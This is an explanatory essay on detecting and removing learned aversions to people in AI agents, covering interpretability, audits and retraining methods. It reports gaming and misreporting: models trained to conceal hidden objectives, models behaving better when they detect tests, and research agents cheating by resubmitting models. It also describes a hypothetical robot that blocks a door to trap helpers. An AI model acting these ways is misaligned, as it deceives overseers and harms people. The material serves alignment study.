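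The team looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They picked out 11 by eye whose activations followed the cheese. If these channels matter because they locate the cheese, importing their activations from another maze should change the agent's choice only when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze. The team tested this across 200 mazes by checking the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry other information.

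The team could also send the agent to a chosen place, though only in some parts of the maze, by setting one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network had other ways of following cheese that the team hadn't found.

The study looked only at attraction to cheese, but its method also applies to aversions. A developer could find the channels that track a person's position and replace their activations with those from a run where the person stood somewhere else. If the robot then swerves around that other spot, even though nobody is there, those channels help drive the avoidance.

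A negative result would be harder to interpret. The network followed cheese in several ways, so silencing one might leave the behaviour intact. An intervention could also work in only one direction. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations largely stopped the agent from seeking cheese, but adding it had no effect. With the corresponding difference for the top right-hand corner, only adding worked. A developer who tried only adding or only subtracting could wrongly rule out the right channels.

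### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to the character traits of language models in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a persona vector is built from a plain description of a trait. A program collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. A developer can then monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point along the vector, or steer it by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes. Steering is used here to find out what the vector controls, though it can also serve as a repair.

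Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, using its answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In a game where the model decides how much of $100 to give another player, it gave $15 on average, and up to $55 when the researchers added three times the vector. Subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector made the model give more again. Selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism, and an aversion to people may not be the reverse of liking them. If so, a low reading on a friendliness vector would be poor evidence of dislike.

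Sun and Zhang found partly separate vectors for the model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism from others, which is their most useful result for diagnosing aversions. An instrumental aversion, unlike a non-instrumental one, depends on what the agent expects people to do. If raising a model's expectations of people ended its avoidance, that would suggest the aversion was instrumental. Sun and Zhang didn't run this test, and they studied one small model in one-off games with anonymous partners.

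The model's choices also didn't match its words. When the researchers steered it towards forgiveness after another player had betrayed it, a second model rated its answers as more forgiving, but the steered model trusted the other player with less money and talked about rebuilding confidence in small steps. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that scaling such vectors changes a model's scores on a personality questionnaire almost proportionally, with one exception. The forgiveness result gives developers reason to be wary of taking a better questionnaire score as proof that a model treats others better.

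### Audits for hidden behaviour

Unlike all of these tests, an audit doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular aversion first. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

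With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hindered with others. One that steered the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, apparently because steering produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

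One of the behaviours depended on a class of people. The model gave only positive feedback to anyone who said they were a researcher at Anthropic, and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to ask about. A swap test would easily have exposed the favouritism, but only if somebody had thought to swap the user's employer.

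These results may overstate how well the methods work, since the researchers put the behaviours in deliberately, with narrow extra training that can leave clear traces. An aversion that builds up gradually through reward could be more diffuse. Ten guesses per run is also generous. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22 per cent.

### Agents that pass and still have the aversion

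A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one of each, the models ranked them correctly between 76 per cent of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. These figures are closer to an upper limit, because the models were asked directly and may not consider the question unprompted. Counting how often models mention being tested gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

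Real requests with only the label changed make a safer test than invented ones. Two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name are easy to recognise as a test, and a model trained to appear fair may well treat them alike. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, though. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change in a model as the others did.

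Reasoning before answering can also hide a disposition. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. With reasoning on, a copy whose training data was 75 per cent harmful gave the acceptable answer about 1 percentage point less often than a copy trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. The copies' activations had shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so measuring them revealed a change that the ordinary behavioural test missed. Reading the copies' reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers.

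The evidence that reasoning hides a disposition comes from only one of Kaplan's two small models, because the other can't reason before answering. Nobody has shown the same effect for an aversion to people. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a swap test should cover the agent with and without reasoning. Otherwise, the company may certify the agent in one setting and run it in the other.

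Aversions that appear only in rare situations are the hardest to find. Suppose an agent turns people away only when they ask it to stop a job halfway through, which happens in one request in 1,000. A swap test on 200 randomly chosen requests has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such request. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 requests, and one flipped decision among 3,000 would look like noise. The tester would do better to write several hundred requests to stop a job halfway, but that requires guessing what triggers the aversion.

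## How to prevent or undo a learned aversion

Some aversions are worth keeping, so developers who find one still have to decide whether to remove it. Most developers would keep an assistant's readiness to end abusive conversations, for example, but not curtness towards everyone who uses the same slang as abusers.

An aversion to a class can also be worth keeping, though an accurate belief about a group doesn't justify every use of it. Suppose a delivery robot keeps farther from children than from adults because children change direction suddenly. The robot has no time to find out how careful each child is, and the extra distance doesn't inconvenience the child. Delivering last to houses with children would be harder to defend, because those families would wait longer.

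Retraining can remove justified caution. Suppose a robot injures a child once in every 10,000 close passes, and loses 10,000 points for an injury and 0.2 points for keeping away. It then loses 1 point on average per close pass, so it should keep away. If trainers made it pass close 1,000 times, there would be a 90 per cent chance that no injury occurred, in which case the robot would learn that passing close is safe. Designers should set safety distances like this by a fixed rule rather than let the robot learn them from experience.

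In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives another reason to leave some avoidance in place. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means avoiding an experience because it would change what one wants. A chatbot might do well to avoid users who reward it for encouraging their harmful plans. But an agent that disliked people could protect its dislike the same way, by avoiding the meetings that would correct it.

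### Starting values and training partners

The earliest remedy is to start the agent with optimistic values. If the office robot initially values asking for help at 10, it stops asking after four busy people in a row, compared with one if it starts at 0.5. This protection soon wears off. After a few mixed outcomes, the robot's estimate falls below 3, and two busy people in a row are then enough to make it stop.

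Optimism helps more when an agent chooses among groups. The learner in Bai and colleagues' simulation neglected untried groups because its starting estimate of their success rate was too low. If it had started at 95 per cent, above the true rate of 90 per cent, a failure would have made its favourite group look worse than the untried ones, so it would have been more likely to switch.

The main drawback of optimism is that the agent also tries actions that really are bad. Optimism is also hard to maintain in a neural network. The network's estimates share weights, so bad outcomes elsewhere can lower its estimate for people before the agent has met any.

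Designers can also balance the agent's training partners so that no visible trait predicts who is reliable. In the boat race, agents from balanced communities ended up sorting partners slightly more by conduct than by colour. But designers can balance only the traits they think of, and ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations. Balanced training also doesn't stop an agent from learning a bias later, in a workplace where the groups differ in reliability.

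### What exploration costs

The most direct remedy for an agent that has stopped asking for help is to make it ask sometimes. As calculated earlier, if an office robot with a learning rate of 0.5 must ask on 5 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise do alone, it still asks on only 17 per cent of tasks. Its average reward is 0.17 per task, compared with 1 if it always asked.

More generally, the share of tasks on which the robot asks is

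1/(1 − q + q/ε)

where ε is the rate of forced asking and q is the share of its requests that it makes while its estimate is below 0. Here q is 0.25, because the robot needs two forced requests on average to recover and then makes six voluntary ones before it relapses. Raising ε shortens the wait between forced requests but leaves q unchanged, because the estimate moves only when the robot asks. A smaller learning step reduces q, because each bad outcome then lowers the estimate less. At a learning rate of 0.1, q is about 0.013.

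| Forced asking when the robot would avoid it | Tasks on which it asks, learning rate 0.5 | Tasks on which it asks, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% |

In this example, cutting the learning rate to a fifth helps more than quadrupling the exploration. But a low learning rate also slows the correction of a bad prior. Suppose the robot starts at −3 and every request brings the average reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate rises above 0 after 14 requests, which takes about 280 tasks if the robot is forced to ask on 5 per cent of them. At 0.5, it takes three requests, or about 60 tasks. A sensible compromise is to start with a high learning rate and lower it later.

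Forced requests increase the robot's average reward here because asking is worthwhile on average. If people were so unhelpful that asking brought an average reward of −1, forcing the robot to ask on 5 per cent of tasks would reduce its average reward by 0.05 per task, and forcing it to ask on 20 per cent would reduce it by 0.2. A lucky outcome could also lead to a run of voluntary requests that reduced the reward further. Each request also interrupts the person being asked.

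### Changing the reward

Exploration can't undo an aversion that comes from a penalty for being near people, because more contact only confirms the agent's low estimate of its value. The designers have to remove the penalty or replace it with one for what they want to prevent, such as collisions.

A bonus for contact is risky because it can make the robot keep asking people who usually can't help. Suppose the robot gets 2 extra points for every request. If people help only one time in ten, asking is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 without the bonus and 1.4 with it.

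An agent that avoids people may also never find out that its reward has changed. If the company has kept records of old meetings, it can recalculate their rewards to reflect the change and use off-policy learning to retrain the agent on them. This works badly if the agent has avoided people for so long that the records contain few meetings.

### Extinction and relapse

Another remedy is to retrain the agent on many harmless or helpful meetings with the people it avoids. Psychologists do something similar with rats they have taught to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks. They play the tone without shocks until the rats stop freezing, and they call this fading of the response extinction.

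The office robot's learning rule implies that extinction erases the fear, because the rule stores a single value and each harmless tone moves it towards 0. Classical theories of conditioning make the same prediction. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept that it is wrong, because an extinguished fear can come back:

- In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed.
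- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives another shock, even without the tone.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened.

*Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* traces the first report of relapse to Pavlov, who saw an extinguished salivary response return in one of his dogs after a delay. Mark Bouton and others later found many causes of relapse in people and other animals.

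According to *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, the usual explanation is that extinction creates a new memory that competes with the original fear memory. Suppose the original memory produces a fear of 1.0, and the new one subtracts 0.9 in the room where extinction took place but only 0.3 elsewhere. The animal would show a fear of 0.1 in that room and 0.7 outside it, although nothing bad has happened since extinction.

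*Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* reports a test in mice of whether extinction in several places prevents renewal. Mice that had gone through extinction in several places froze less in new places two days later than mice that had gone through it in one, but this advantage had disappeared after 30 days. In the place where the mice had first learned the fear, the number of extinction places made no difference at either time.

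Developers can borrow test designs from this research. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* describes the ABA design, in which an animal learns the fear in place A, goes through extinction in place B and returns to A for the test. In the ABC design, the test is in a third place. A developer who corrects a robot's aversion in a training hall should test the robot both in the office where it learned the aversion and in an unfamiliar building.

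### Do networks forget or only stop?

There is growing evidence that fine-tuning a neural network often suppresses what it learned before without erasing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an invented grammar. In one version, each symbol could expand in six ways. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on this grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six expansions.

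The deleted rules soon fell from half of the rules in the networks' output to nearly zero. The networks could still interpret a deleted rule when it appeared in text they had to continue, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The team saw a similar gap in a network trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

The time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time needed to forget the underlying disposition was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the suppression time and quadruple the forgetting time. A low learning rate protects an agent from overreacting to bad luck, but it may also preserve an old disposition for longer.

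A robot that has unlearned an aversion to people should still remember what they look like. Suppressing the aversion is a problem only if something brings the unwanted behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that reminders of the original training can bring it back. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

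Researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make a model hostile to humans, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt had features of code. The same happened when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard tests, but 25 per cent of the time when the instructions asked for answers as text in the Python programming language.

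This looks like renewal. After retraining, a support agent that had learned contempt for customers from old complaint tickets might be polite in ordinary chat but contemptuous again when a message was formatted as a ticket. The retraining would still be worthwhile, since Dubiński and colleagues found that such measures also reduced misalignment when the cue was present. But good results on standard tests would be weak evidence that the agent had stopped showing contempt when responding to tickets.

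Later training can also bring back what earlier training suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts. Fine-tuning on harmless text about other subjects restored the facts if its sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones. A company that retrains an agent to remove an aversion should therefore repeat its tests after every later update, even one unrelated to people.

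### Inoculation prompting

Preventing a disposition from spreading may be easier than undoing it later. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals often but still answered in English.

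Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than models trained without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. In a simple model with two possible replies, an example pushes the model towards its reply with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that reply. If an instruction to be contemptuous raises p for a contemptuous reply from 0.01 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the push is about a tenth as strong.

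*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to class aversion. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

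A company could try the same with a hiring model trained on past decisions that favoured teal applicants. It would add "Prefer teal applicants" to the training prompts and remove the instruction after training. The company would have to know about the bias in advance. The restaurant result is also only an analogy for bias against people.

The instruction's wording matters a great deal. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better the more strongly they brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But in a test on agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. A well-behaved model may also refuse to play the role. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its first instructions often failed to bring out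 the unwanted trait, and asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

Inoculation can also leave a trigger, a prompt that brings the misalignment back. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring out misaligned answers in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that prompts resembling the inoculation can act as triggers even when they mean the opposite. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed harmless in the original study, also gave misaligned answers when test prompts mentioned education. Using an invented word in the inoculation doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every tested prompt containing the invented word increased misalignment.

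In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training the model on its own answers reduced these effects but didn't remove them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further step, training the model to give its ordinary answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

Both 2025 papers tested inoculation only in supervised training, in which a model copies example answers. Anthropic has also used it in reinforcement learning, where it largely kept cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. Inoculation might therefore also prevent aversions learned through reward, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

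### Editing the network

A developer who has found the activations behind an aversion can try to change them directly. Steering with persona vectors has altered how generously a small model treats another player, and requires no new experience with people. A related method steers a model towards the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards, so the model has less need to learn the trait itself.

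The main danger is that the activations behind the aversion may also do something useful. Suppose a robot values a corridor at 3 − 2 × person, where "person" is 1 if it detects somebody and 0 otherwise, and brakes whenever "person" is above 0.5. Subtracting 1 from the signal whenever the robot detects somebody stops it from avoiding people, but also stops it from braking for them. Moving the weight of −2 toward 0 would be safer, if the developer could find it. In a large network, the two effects may be hard to separate.

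Edits to the weights can also suppress a behaviour without removing what the model learned. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a model from revealing a memorised secret. A probe could still detect the secret in the edited model, and training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. An aversion might return in the same way if the agent resumed learning under the reward that produced it.

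### Can AI agents find the remedies?

Developers may soon leave much of the search for remedies to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models. One was social bias, which they defined as letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes.

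For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities.

The agents' score was the geometric mean, across three to five tests, of the share of the possible improvement they achieved. A method that achieved 90 per cent on two tests and nothing on a third would score 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

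Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison.

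The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The reported results include none of these attempts.

The method needs good tests of the fault. Optimising against a single test didn't produce improvements that carried over to other tests, so a company that wanted to remove an aversion to people would have to build several different swap tests first and hold one back. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where a new aversion would be most likely to form.

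### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes argues that developers face a dilemma over how long an agent should keep revising what it wants. He considers a future AI that works somewhat like a brain, with one process that learns about the world and another that adjusts its desires to fit its reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its flaws. If that process stops early, the agent may keep any mistakes it has made so far.

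If the office robot's designers stop its learning after a week, it may be one of the many robots that gave up on people after a few bad outcomes. If they let it keep learning, it may discover that a person who can't leave the room always helps. Blocking the door would then earn a reward of +3 every time, compared with an average of 1 for asking politely.

Stopping the robot's learning after it has learned that people are useful and before it discovers the door might work, but Byrnes doubts that this works in general, because the intended lesson may not come first. An AI that people scold for misleading them could learn not to get caught before it learns not to mislead, which would leave no good moment to stop.

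He thinks it is more promising to block only some updates. He thinks human compassion, for example, updates only when other people are physically present, and that this is why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they would benefit.

But selective updating can also preserve a fear. Byrnes gives the example of people who are afraid of spiders. Just thinking of a spider sets off a bodily reaction, and nothing in the brain marks that reaction as a mistake, so encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. Carefully designed exposure therapy may be necessary. The robot that receives a penalty for believing a person is near could keep its aversion in the same way if its assessor stopped learning too soon.

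Another option is to edit the agent so that it strongly values people's welfare, then prevent later updates from weakening that value. Byrnes once proposed a version of this plan but has become more pessimistic about it. An agent's concepts keep changing as it learns, so a fixed desire can come to mean something else. A robot that had learned to value the people in its corridor would have to decide whether an operator speaking through another machine counts as a person. One reader replied that language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. But those intuitions come partly from human writing, from which base models also seem to have learned to favour their own group.
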